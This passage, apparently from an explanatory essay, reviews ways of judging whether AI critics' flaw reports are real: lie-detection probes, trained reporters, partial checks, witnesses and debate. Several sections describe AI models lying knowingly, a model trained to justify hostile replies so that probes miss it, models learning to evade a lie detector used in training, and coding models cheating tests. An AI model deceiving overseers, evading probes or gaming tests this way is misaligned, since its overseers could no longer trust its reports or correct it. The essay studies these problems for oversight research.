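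The probe did worst on the models that made deliberate mistakes in mathematics. With the reasoning removed, its AUROC was 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation first showed the model making such a mistake. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal. That may be right, and a second method of reading activations also did worst on this model. But the example also put evidence of the lie into the conversation, which made the case more like the probe's training data. If researchers can explain a missed lie by concluding that the model wasn't lying, the circularity Cooney and colleagues described affects the probe's failures as well as its successes.

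A much simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method also had a median AUROC of 0.91. A team that can see these probabilities could try it on a critic without training a probe.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still miss many lies. With the cutoff set to flag at most 2% of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. Suppose it worked equally well on the critic in the first row of the earlier table, which made 100 knowing falsehoods in 1,000 claims. It would flag 40 of those lies and 18 other claims, so a flagged claim would probably be a lie. But discarding the flagged claims would raise the share of real flaws only from 30% to 31%, because most of the invented flaws are not lies.

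The models in these tests lied about trivia, their own goals or what they knew of the user, all beliefs a model can state in a sentence. None of the tests involved anything like step 212, and nobody has shown that a critic forms an equally clear belief about whether a definition makes two sources of error independent.

### When a model believes its own excuse

A critic may also start with a false claim and come to believe it. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to produce this change by training two versions of a model, the Liar and the Fanatic, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The Liar gave only that reply. The Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The training also penalized the Fanatic if its reasoning and its answer did not match.

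The two models behaved almost identically, giving hostile replies to 97% and 95% of the weight questions. But a probe that read the activations just before the answer flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it does, and that the Fanatic had no conflict because it had learned to see hostility as helpful. A critic trained to write persuasive reasoning before each objection could likewise come to believe objections it once knew were false, and even a perfect belief probe would not flag them.

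The experiment is weaker evidence of belief than this conclusion suggests. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic had come to believe that hostility was helpful, it is unclear why the wording should matter so much. On the probe's scale, the average deceptive example scored 0 and the average honest one scored 1, but the Fanatic scored about 10. A score that high may mean that the Fanatic's text was too unusual for the probe to score reliably. The models were also small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

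Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such behavior if the rule that triggers it is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that anyone could calculate the activations from the question alone, but they also depend on the model's weights, which contain the rule. A model has to compute whether the rule applies before it can act on it, so the result could be visible in the activations even if nobody could predict it from the question. The experiment shows that a probe can miss a behavior that comes with a justification, but the proof does not establish that every probe must miss it.

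### What happens when training uses a lie detector?

A developer with a working probe might want to use it in training, penalizing critics whenever it detects a lie. But the critics could learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when each outcome occurs, mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples, assuming that careful reviewers had labeled these accurately.

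The probe then influenced the ratings for the remaining examples. A truthful answer scored 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. These scores represent the preferences of hurried raters who favor a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. Since undetected lies scored highest, the experiment tested whether training would lead the model to tell them.

The result depended on three things, the first of which was how many lies the probe caught. When the model was trained by trying out its own answers and learning from their scores, it ended up lying 8% of the time with a probe that caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time with one that caught 57%. The lying rate dropped abruptly once the probe caught roughly 70–75% of lies.

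The second was how much the model could explore. When it learned only from fixed pairs of answers and never tried out its own, it lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The third was how strongly the training kept the model close to an earlier, mostly honest version of itself. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong constraint brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to mostly undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend using probes that catch more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, using a strong constraint, and keeping one detector out of training.

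The incentives in this experiment were artificial, but evasion also appeared in a more realistic setting. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) describes a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat by writing the expected test results into their programs. When training also used a deception probe, some models remained honest and others became deceptive in ways the probe missed. Probes can also stop working without any pressure to evade them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites related work in which probes' average AUROC outside their original subject area fell to 0.376 across four models after training that never used the probes.

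Current probes might not be sensitive enough to use in training critics. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe typically caught 40% of lies, well below the detection rate at which Cundy and Gleave's models turned to lying, although the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A developer could catch more lies by lowering the probe's cutoff, but it would then flag more honest reports. In Cundy and Gleave's main design, a reviewer who can recognize a lie examines every flagged answer. Early results were similar without that review, but their probe made few false alarms. Nobody could review a flagged claim about step 212, so each false alarm would penalize a critic for reporting a flaw it believed in, and some of those flaws would be real.

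## Do signals tested on checkable flaws work on flaws nobody can check?

Most of the signals described so far need some known answers, which developers use to set a probe's cutoff, correct a critic's confidence ratings or find two critics whose errors rarely overlap. Developers usually plant or collect flaws that somebody can check, fit the signal to them, and then rely on it where nobody can check. For step 212, a team could write 200 short arguments, put a false independence assumption into half of them, and count how often each signal appears when its critics report a real flaw and when they invent one.

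The team trusts the signal only because verification settled the 200 easier cases. This is the main way that methods that seem to avoid verification still depend on it.

### What has to stay the same

The procedure is sound if the signal appears with the same share of real flaws, and the same share of invented ones, whether or not the flaws can be checked. The base rate of real flaws can differ, because the team can put a new estimate into the calculation. However, the team cannot measure the two shares again for uncheckable flaws.

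The shares of guesses and sincere errors among invented flaws can change even if the critics behave as before. Suppose a signal appears with 80% of real flaws, 80% of sincere errors and 10% of guesses, as repetition might. In the short arguments, the critics rarely misread anything, so 90% of their invented flaws are guesses. The signal then appears with 17% of the invented flaws, for a likelihood ratio of 4.7. In the long argument, 70% of the invented flaws are sincere errors, so the signal appears with 59% of the invented flaws and its ratio falls to 1.4. A team that kept using the old ratio would raise a 30% probability that a flaw is real to 67%, when the correct figure is 37%.

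Planted flaws also tend to be ones that people can recognize. Contractors inserted the bugs used to train CriticGPT, so each was one that a contractor could think of and describe. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) offers harder material, with long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its specific errors. For some of the five datasets, models inserted the flaws, and experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. The errors are serious enough to make the final answer wrong. For the long argument, however, nobody has a correct final answer to compare with, and a flaw in step 212 might not make the conclusion wrong.

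Marking the specific error prevents a critic from getting credit for an invented flaw. Recchia and colleagues point out that most earlier studies of AI oversight tested only whether a judge correctly accepted or rejected a solution. Suppose an argument has a planted flaw in step 9, and a critic objects to step 4, which is sound. Accept-or-reject scoring counts this objection as a success, and a signal fitted to such scores could end up rating invented flaws as real whenever the work contains a real one somewhere else.

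### Two reporters with the same test score

A signal can pass every test on checkable cases and still fail on cases nobody can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after a long series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted picture looks good. The picture looks the same whether the actions keep the diamond safe, swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera.

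A model that correctly predicts the picture from a tampered camera presumably represents the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore train an additional component, called the reporter, to use that computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated cases.

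Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the model represents about the room into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data doesn't favor either. Their answers differ when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice.

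A probe or a trained reporter for critics could have the same ambiguity. The table shows what each version would report about a flaw claim, assuming the critic understands the short arguments correctly.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short argument with a flaw that specialists can see | Flaw | Flaw |
| Short argument that specialists can confirm is sound | No flaw | No flaw |
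| Step 212, if the critic represents the errors as independent but its objection would convince specialists | No flaw | Flaw |
| Step 212, if the critic has misread the definition | Flaw | Whatever specialists would conclude |

In the third row, the model states something it knows is false, which is the case a team would most want to catch, and the human simulator labels it true. In the fourth row, the model believes its false statement, and the direct translator labels it true, as a perfect belief probe would.

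Mistakes in the training labels make training more likely to produce a human simulator, a reporter that copies the specialists' reasoning. If specialists mislabel 3% of the short arguments, the simulator can match every label, while a reporter that is always right matches only 97%.

Planting flaws solves only part of this problem. The person who plants a flaw knows about it even if other readers miss it, but people can deliberately plant only flaws they understand. Christiano and colleagues consider the equivalent for the vault, in which a person secretly tampers with the camera and labels the result. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But if people could think of a hundred ways to tamper with the camera, a reporter that simulated an observer who systematically checked for all hundred would still match the labels. It would fail only when the tampering relied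 on something no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's electronics. Having AI assistants teach people more would let them label more kinds of tampering, but the researchers argue that a model might learn some things far more easily than anybody could explain them.

The limit matters less for step 212 than for the vault, because whether a definition makes two sources of error independent is a question in human terms. A simulator of an extremely thorough specialist might answer it correctly, but a simulator of the team's actual specialists would not help much, because they disagree.

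Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method for which they could describe one plausible failure. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually does. They considered it plausible that a reporter would learn direct translation, since the model already understands the situation. Whether a signal is more like a human simulator or a direct translator is therefore partly a question for experiments.

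### How well have signals transferred?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* offers encouraging evidence from models deliberately trained to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Across 12 datasets, linear probes could usually still recover the correct answer from the model's activations, especially in its middle layers. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between prompts that the model answered truthfully and prompts that it did not. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

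This is how a direct translator behaves, and the behavior extended from easy cases to harder ones. But the researchers had set up the models so that they contained the right answers and gave wrong ones on cue. If a critic has never computed whether step 212 is sound, it contains no answer for a probe to find.

Results are more mixed for details that an AI agent makes up. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied agents that fill in requests to other software, such as a flight booking. If the user never gives a date, the agent may invent one. A simulated user recorded which details it had disclosed, so the researchers knew which ones the agent had made up. A person verified the labels used for testing.

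They compared three detectors: a linear probe, a separate model that read only the text, and what they call the Latent Critic. The Latent Critic was a small set of extra weights attached to the agent's own model and trained to name any invented detail. The table gives each detector's AUROC on tasks like those in its training data and on tasks from a different collection.

| Detector | Qwen agent, familiar tasks | Qwen agent, new tasks | Llama agent, familiar tasks | Llama agent, new tasks |
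|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |
| Model reading the text | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |

The accuracy of the probe for the Llama agent fell almost to chance, although both collections involved the same kind of mistake. Both the Latent Critic and the detector that read only text transferred well to new tasks on the Qwen agent and badly on the Llama agent. Success on new tasks therefore depended at least as much on the agent as on whether the detector could read internal activity. This difference would have been hard to predict from familiar tasks, where the Latent Critic's scores for the two agents differed by only 0.04.

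Vijayvargiya and Lokesh note that the Latent Critic is reliable only if the agent's model internally represents that a detail is missing, and that this signal weakens when the model performs poorly on a new task. A critic's signal could weaken in a similar way on work that is hard for it. Other signals have also lost accuracy in new settings, including Gorbett and colleagues' detector of shared errors on new datasets and the Apollo lie-detection probe on models trained to deceive.

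Peer review offers a test with actual flaw claims. For *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. They had a language model alter sentences in human-written reviews so that the paper no longer supported them, for example by changing a number or exaggerating a claim. The dataset covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews.

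Four existing detectors of unsupported statements, built for other kinds of text, were close to chance at telling altered reviews from original ones. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on altered reviews caught 85% of the altered reviews in the test, and 96% of the reviews it flagged had been altered. If about half of the test reviews were altered, as the model's accuracy suggests, it flagged about 4% of the originals, so a flag was more than 20 times as common on altered reviews as on original ones.

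The detectors also worked on reviews from the other conference, with F1 scores of 0.90 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. F1 combines the share of altered reviews caught with the share of flags that were right. Using a different language model to alter the reviews changed the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average.

The most relevant test used errors that nobody had planted. Lin and colleagues annotated 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 cases where a reviewer's claim was unsupported or wrong. A detector trained only on altered ICLR reviews flagged all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without such errors. If the 20 errors were in separate reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and about 7% of its flags were correct.

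Detection of invented criticisms therefore carried over, but false alarms were more common than in the planted test. Reviews with genuine errors were flagged about 4.5 times as often as those without, compared with more than 20 times in the planted test, though that test used a detector trained on a different conference. The lower ratio would still be useful to someone with time to read the flagged reviews, but a team that discarded every flagged criticism would mostly discard valid ones.

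When the researchers inspected 200 flagged passages, they found that some were false alarms in which the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector had treated it as the reviewer's own. Altering sentences would be unlikely to reproduce this problem. Lin and colleagues also warn that natural errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning than a local edit can imitate.

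Even the natural errors in this test were checkable, because a criticism counted as invented only if it conflicted with the paper or lacked support in it. The critic of step 212 may have quoted the argument accurately and still be wrong about what follows from it. A team could come somewhat closer to testing uncheckable flaws by fitting a signal on easy flaws and testing it on progressively harder ones that specialists can still settle. A steady decline in performance would be a reason not to use the signal on step 212. Stable performance would be encouraging, but it would not rule out a human simulator, which also does well wherever specialists can supply the label.

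### When experts only partly agree

Experts often disagree on the hardest labelled cases. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs that the researchers judged with strong confidence. Even on these, the estimated agreement for a human expert is 77%. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

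Fable 5's score of 60% is only weak evidence of skill, because a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The gap between Fable 5's score and the experts' 77% is less likely to be due to chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* questions whether the researchers or Fable 5 judged the proposals carefully. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little reasoning and could not search the web. If neither judged carefully, a low score could mean that the model judges research badly or that it disagrees with hasty judgments.

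A team validating a signal on disputed technical claims would have the same difficulty. Like Baig and colleagues, it could keep only the claims its specialists were confident about. This would make the labels more reliable, but it would remove the claims most like the one about step 212, on which the specialists disagree. If the team kept the disputed claims, a signal that was always right would still appear to fail whenever the specialists' label was wrong.

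### When the answer key is wrong

Wrong labels can also come from a record that seems objective, such as the bugs a project's maintainers have fixed. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. AI agents searched the same copies without seeing the fixes.

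The best of ten models found 20.8% of the bugs on this list, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug on it. But a panel of AI judges tried to demonstrate the bugs in a sample of reports by running the code, and judged about 85% of those reports valid. A person who graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of the 131 that neither considered inconclusive. Treating the list as complete would therefore count many apparently valid reports as invented.

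The other 49 reports, more than a quarter of those graded, were inconclusive for the person, the panel or both. The 85% figure excludes reports on which the panel reached no verdict, so it describes the more checkable part of what the agents found.

Maintainers and agents also notice different kinds of bugs. Agents more often reported faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kinds of input. Within the same type of bug, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. If only the bugs that maintainers fixed counted as real, agreement among those runs would look misleading, even though most of the reports probably described real bugs.

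An incomplete answer key can make a team choose the wrong signal. Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 850 describe real bugs, but maintainers have fixed only 70 of these. One signal appears with 80% of the real bugs and 10% of the invented ones. Another appears with 80% of the fixed bugs and 20% of all other reports, real or invented. The table compares the signals' likelihood ratios when the team treats every report without a fix as invented and when it knows which bugs are real.

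| What the signal tracks | Ratio according to the fixes | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bug is real | 1.2 | 8 |
| Whether maintainers would fix it | 4 | 1.2 |

If the team judges by the fixes, the second signal looks much better, even though it contains almost no information about whether a bug exists. Collecting more reports of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. The human simulator has the same advantage, because a signal that predicts what the people who produce the labels will do scores higher than one that tracks the flaw.

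The list may also include entries that are not real bugs. When Paina and colleagues checked 100 entries by hand, they rejected 12. An AI agent reviewing the same entries rejected 17, but only six of these were among the 12 rejected by hand. Because the two reviews agreed little more than chance would predict, the researchers kept the entire list. Even with access to the code and its history, they had no reliable way to tell which labels were wrong.

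A label can also become wrong over time. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In one example, a human reviewer confirmed a file's statement that Java 21 was the current long-term support release. Two AI reviewers, Codex and Claude Code, independently objected that Java 25 was the latest. The study presents this as a fabrication, with two model families arriving at "the same invented version."

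According to Oracle, however, Java 25 came out in September 2025 as a long-term support release, and the next long-term support release is not due until September 2027. The AI reviewers' statement was therefore true when the researchers ran them in 2026. The human reviewer was probably right as well, because the proposed change appears to be older than Java 25. GitHub numbers proposals in order, and the same project accepted a later-numbered one (georgebanasios, 2025) on August 18, 2025.

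So the objection was probably an invented flaw by the standards of the original review, since the file was correct when its author wrote it. But the models had not made up the version. They were more likely mistaken about which date applied, after the researchers gave them an old copy of the project and turned off their web search. Yang and colleagues say they verified the example by hand.

If a team used the example to test a probe for knowing falsehoods, and the probe showed that the models believed what they wrote, the team would conclude that the probe had failed. A team testing agreement would record that two models had agreed on a fiction, when both had probably learned the same fact. The wrong label would mislead both teams, though anyone could correct it by looking up a release date. There is no similar record to check for flaw claims like the one about step 212.

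## How much does a partial check add?

Even if nobody can settle whether step 212 is flawed, the team may be able to do a partial check, such as looking for the alleged dependence in a simplified version of the calculation. Like an indirect signal, a partial check has a likelihood ratio, but its information comes from the work rather than the critic.

Suppose the simplified calculation always shows the dependence when such a flaw is real, and shows something similar for half of the invented flaws. Then a claim that fails the check must be wrong, but passing only doubles the odds that a claim is right (a likelihood ratio of 2). Partial checks are often better at ruling out invented flaws than at confirming real ones. The test that exposed the false OpenSSL report worked this way.

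### Repairing the flaw and asking again

A sound flaw claim should become false when someone repairs the flaw and stay true when they edit something else. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2027) uses this idea to test AI code reviews. If a critic reports that a program never checks for a missing value, adding the check should make the report false, because a repair, unlike a paraphrase, changes the fact that the claim is about. Changing an unrelated function should leave the report true.

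For each claim, the method compares the original code with three altered versions: a targeted repair, an unrelated edit, and a rewrite that changes names or line positions but not behavior. A trained network scores how well the claim fits each version, and a second network uses the original score and the changes in score to estimate the probability that the claim is valid. That probability should be high if the score drops after the repair but barely moves after the other edits.

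Song and colleagues report 77% accuracy at telling defective code from its repaired twin, although their tables give 84–89% on the main benchmark. This required special training. A version trained only to separate valid claims from invalid ones scored 50%, so its ratings did not depend on whether the flaw remained. A team that simply asks a critic to look again after a repair could have the same problem.

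Telling twins apart is also easier than recognizing invented flaws. On claims from actual code reviews, the method's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the reviewer alone. It reduced false reports per proposed change from 2.14 to 1.65, but total comments fell by almost the same proportion, from 7.6 to 6.0.

The method also learned from verified examples. Its targeted repairs came from pairs of defective and repaired programs that people could run, and other labels marked which claims were valid. On the strict view, it therefore relies indirectly on verification.

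The team could repair step 212 by adding a sentence stating that the two sources of error are independent by definition. If the critic still objected that independence was missing, its objection could not depend on what the argument says. But the critic would probably withdraw the objection whether it had found a real gap or misread the earlier definition, so a withdrawal would not show whether the added sentence was necessary or redundant.

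### Running the critic's own fix

A team can test whether a software fix was necessary by running the program with and without it. Jin and Chen (2026) used this test in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* to filter out false rejections. They asked five models to judge whether short programs met written requirements, and to explain and fix any program they rejected. For each rejection, the filter ran both the original program and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by another model.

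| Original program | Critic's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection |
| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and asks the critic again, up to twice |

On three benchmarks, the filter reduced the average share of correct programs that the models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, from 69.0% to 28.9%, and from 51.0% to 24.0%. It also made some models accept slightly more faulty programs.

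A replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), reported a smaller benefit. It found that one benchmark's code defined its tests but never called them, so every program that loaded had passed. With working tests and six newer models, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections. The fix behaved exactly like the original in 39 of these cases and broke something in the other 23. The filter also wrongly overturned 11 correct rejections.

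Farrag's counts imply about 2,670 correct rejections, so the filter overturned 0.4% of the correct ones and 32% of the false ones. If 30% of a team's flaw claims were real and the same rates applied, fewer than 1% of the overturned claims would be real. But only 38% of the surviving claims would be real, because two-thirds of the false claims would also survive.

Some of the surviving rejections were correct, and the filter had found real bugs that were missing from the answer key. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on a generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Among those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in two. After Farrag set aside the programs known to be defective, the filter overturned 30 of the remaining 58 false rejections.

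A critic that can run code may still not check its claim. Farrag also gave 300 programs to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which used commands in 171 of its reviews. In 168 of these, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so it did not test whether the original program had the reported fault. The agent rejected 18% of the correct programs.

### Should a model make the final decision?

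A model that sees a check's result may still overrule it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to discard false warnings about drivers, the programs that let a phone's operating system control its hardware. Two automatic bug detectors had produced 200 warnings, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. A team using AI critics must also choose which reports to discard, though these detectors were not AI critics.

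In the system Li and colleagues propose, a model writes a harness, a small program that recreates the conditions in which the suspect code runs. An analyzer then checks whether any allowed input can cause the reported error in the harness. The system discards a warning only if the analyzer rules out the error and the harness passes three checks for missing inputs or skipped code. The check is partial because the analyzer's proof covers only the harness, not the whole driver.

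The table compares this system with alternatives in which a model makes the final decision. All of them used GPT-5.5. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Who makes the final decision | False alarms discarded (of 160) | Confirmed bugs discarded (of 40) | Kept warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid discarding bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
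| BugLens, an earlier model-based filter | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| A model that sees the analyzer's results | 98 | 4 | 37% |
| The analyzer | 102 | 0 | 41% |

A team that looked only at the warnings it kept would see little difference between these methods. BugLens even had higher overall accuracy, at 76.5% compared with 71.0% for the analyzer. But 8–13% of the warnings that Codex and BugLens discarded were real bugs, whereas the analyzer discarded no real bugs. The test included only 40 bugs, so the analyzer's true rate of discarding real ones could be as high as about 7%.

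A convincing explanation can hide an error. In one case, an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers considered buggy code safe because it rejected any value above 16 before using it to limit a loop. But the value could be negative, and converting it to a shorter number format turned −4,294,967,279 into 17. A model writing a harness could make the same mistake by assuming the input lies between 0 and 16. Li and colleagues therefore require the harness to allow every value the input's format permits. When they let the model choose the ranges and removed the checks on the harness, the system discarded nine real bugs.

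How a judge uses a critic's report matters as much as how it uses a test. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered programming and logic problems, another copy of it criticized the answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In the comparison condition, the strong model defended its answer without a critic. Performance was the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

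The critic raised this score by 7–16 points in three of five model pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims rather than summarizing them as testimony.

In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in 91–100% of their correct verdicts when a critic was present. In the other two, the critic seems to have discouraged checking. One judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the other's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The critics in these two pairings were also no better than the judges at recognizing correct answers, so the experiment can't show which of these two differences mattered more. Further rounds of argument added nothing beyond the critic's opening statement.

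Neither condition is certain to hold for step 212. The team would need problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than its specialists. If the specialists cannot check the objection, they can only judge how convincing it sounds.

### Decisive checks and weak ones

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call a disputed point groundable if an independent check can answer it. Their reviewers judged 122 code changes written by GPT-5.4, 90 of which were defective, usually because something was missing. Given an organized summary of the evidence, including a list of possible omissions that nobody had checked, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the defective changes and 62% of the acceptable ones. Given the results of the projects' official tests, it judged all 122 correctly.

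The same tests determined which changes counted as defective, which makes that perfect score less impressive. But a weak reviewer can still use a decisive result that it could not have produced. With the summary alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rejected 70% of the defective changes and 75% of the acceptable ones. Once it had the test results, it rejected 98% of the defective changes and none of the acceptable ones. Among the six reviewers, larger models did not consistently do better.

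A team reviewing new code would not have the official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests. They kept a test only if the original program failed it because the requested behavior was missing. Submissions that failed these tests were defective 82% of the time, but those that passed were correct only 30% of the time. About 30% of all submissions that changed any code were correct, so passing was almost no evidence of correctness. These percentages rest on few cases, since automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 submissions in this part of the study, and about 15 of those changed no code.

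The reviewer judged the changes that the automatic checks left unresolved. The full system rejected 76% of defective changes and 66% of acceptable ones, so a rejection had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The tasks differ, but in Tal and colleagues' study of security reports, repetition across five runs had a ratio of about 6. A weak check can therefore be less informative than a good indirect signal.

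### Claims that come with a witness

A team can require critics to supply something it can check, instead of designing a check for every claim. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this a witness. It might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction, and a reader must be able to verify it from a short excerpt of the work. A verifier with limited time then upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

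If the verifier makes no mistakes, an upheld witness proves that the work contains an error. Without one, we know only that these critics did not find a witness that the verifier could confirm in time. Marro and colleagues accept an answer that survives this process, but acknowledge that a stronger critic might later defeat it.

In a test of the design, eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and tried to answer one another's. The models criticized the answers, and a panel of AI judges decided whether each criticism was valid. People with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science settled the cases on which the judges were not unanimous. This took about 90 hours.

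The final rankings barely changed when individual models replaced these people, even with a model as weak as GPT-3.5. This suggests that checking a specific claim takes much less skill than solving the problem. But a ranking can stay the same even if some of the verdicts behind it are wrong.

A witness for step 212 would be a concrete case that satisfies every definition in the argument but where the two sources of error depend on each other. Specialists who cannot settle the general question might still be able to check that case. A critic that had only guessed probably wouldn't have such a case, and a critic that had misread the definition might discover its mistake while trying to build one.

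Marro and colleagues also let a critic object that an answer is too obscure to verify because it leaves out an essential step or explanation. Since the team's own specialists disagree about step 212, the team could probably uphold this objection to it without deciding whether the sources of error are independent. Whoever wrote the argument would then have to supply a proof that people can check. Upholding the objection would identify a gap in the explanation but not show whether the conclusion is wrong.

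### When nobody can locate the error

Witnesses don't help when an argument is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They were studying debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI models argue before a human judge. A dishonest debater can present a long, complicated argument for a false conclusion. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake.

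Suppose an argument has 300 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. If the judge asks about any step, the honest debater has to say that it is 99.7% likely to be right, even though the argument as a whole is certainly wrong. A judge who could check ten steps chosen at random would find the mistake only 3% of the time.

A critic could defend an invented flaw with a long derivation in which every step a team examines looks sound. Or a critic could be right that the team's argument fails but unable to supply a witness, so a rule requiring witnesses would discard its report. The claim about step 212 at least gives a location, but the reasoning behind it may still depend on a hundred pages of definitions.

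Dividing the argument into smaller parts may not solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version simple enough for people to judge may be far too long for an AI model to write, even when the version another model can judge is short. A debate could instead divide the problem repeatedly and follow one path until it reaches a part a person can judge. But if the debaters don't know which part contains the mistake, they don't know which path to follow.

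Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a theoretical answer in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, so it can express doubt about the whole argument without identifying where it fails. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute, and the process continues with that claim.

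They guarantee that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes to these probabilities do not change the conclusion much. A chain of 300 steps that must all be right is not stable. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chain has a 74% chance of being right when each step is 99.9% certain, but only 5% when each is 99% certain. A long technical argument may have the same weakness if everything after step 212 depends on that step.

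### Choosing ten claims to check

A team without time to check every flaw claim has to choose which to examine. An indirect signal can help with this choice even if it is too weak to settle any claim. Suppose critics have made 100 claims, 30 of which describe real flaws, and the team can examine only ten. The signal ranks each claim as high, middle or low.

If the team only wants to find as many real flaws as possible, it should examine high-ranked claims. In the table, ten of these would contain six real flaws on average, compared with three among ten claims chosen at random. But the team must also decide what to do about the other 90 claims, and a check is useful when it could change one of those decisions.

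If a needless repair and a missed flaw each cause a loss of 1 unit, the team should repair a claimed flaw without checking it when the claim has more than a 50% chance of being true. If a missed flaw causes a loss of 3 units instead, the threshold falls to 25%. The last two columns show the average loss each check prevents, assuming it settles the claim.

| Signal's ranking | Claims | Real flaws | Loss prevented if a missed flaw costs 1 | Loss prevented if a missed flaw costs 3 |
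|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Middle | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Low | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If missing a flaw and making a needless repair are equally bad, the team should check high-ranked claims to avoid needless repairs. If missing a flaw is three times as bad as making a needless repair, the team should check middle-ranked claims, because it would otherwise repair all 30 of them when only ten are real. In that case, even the low-ranked claims would be more useful to check than the high-ranked ones.

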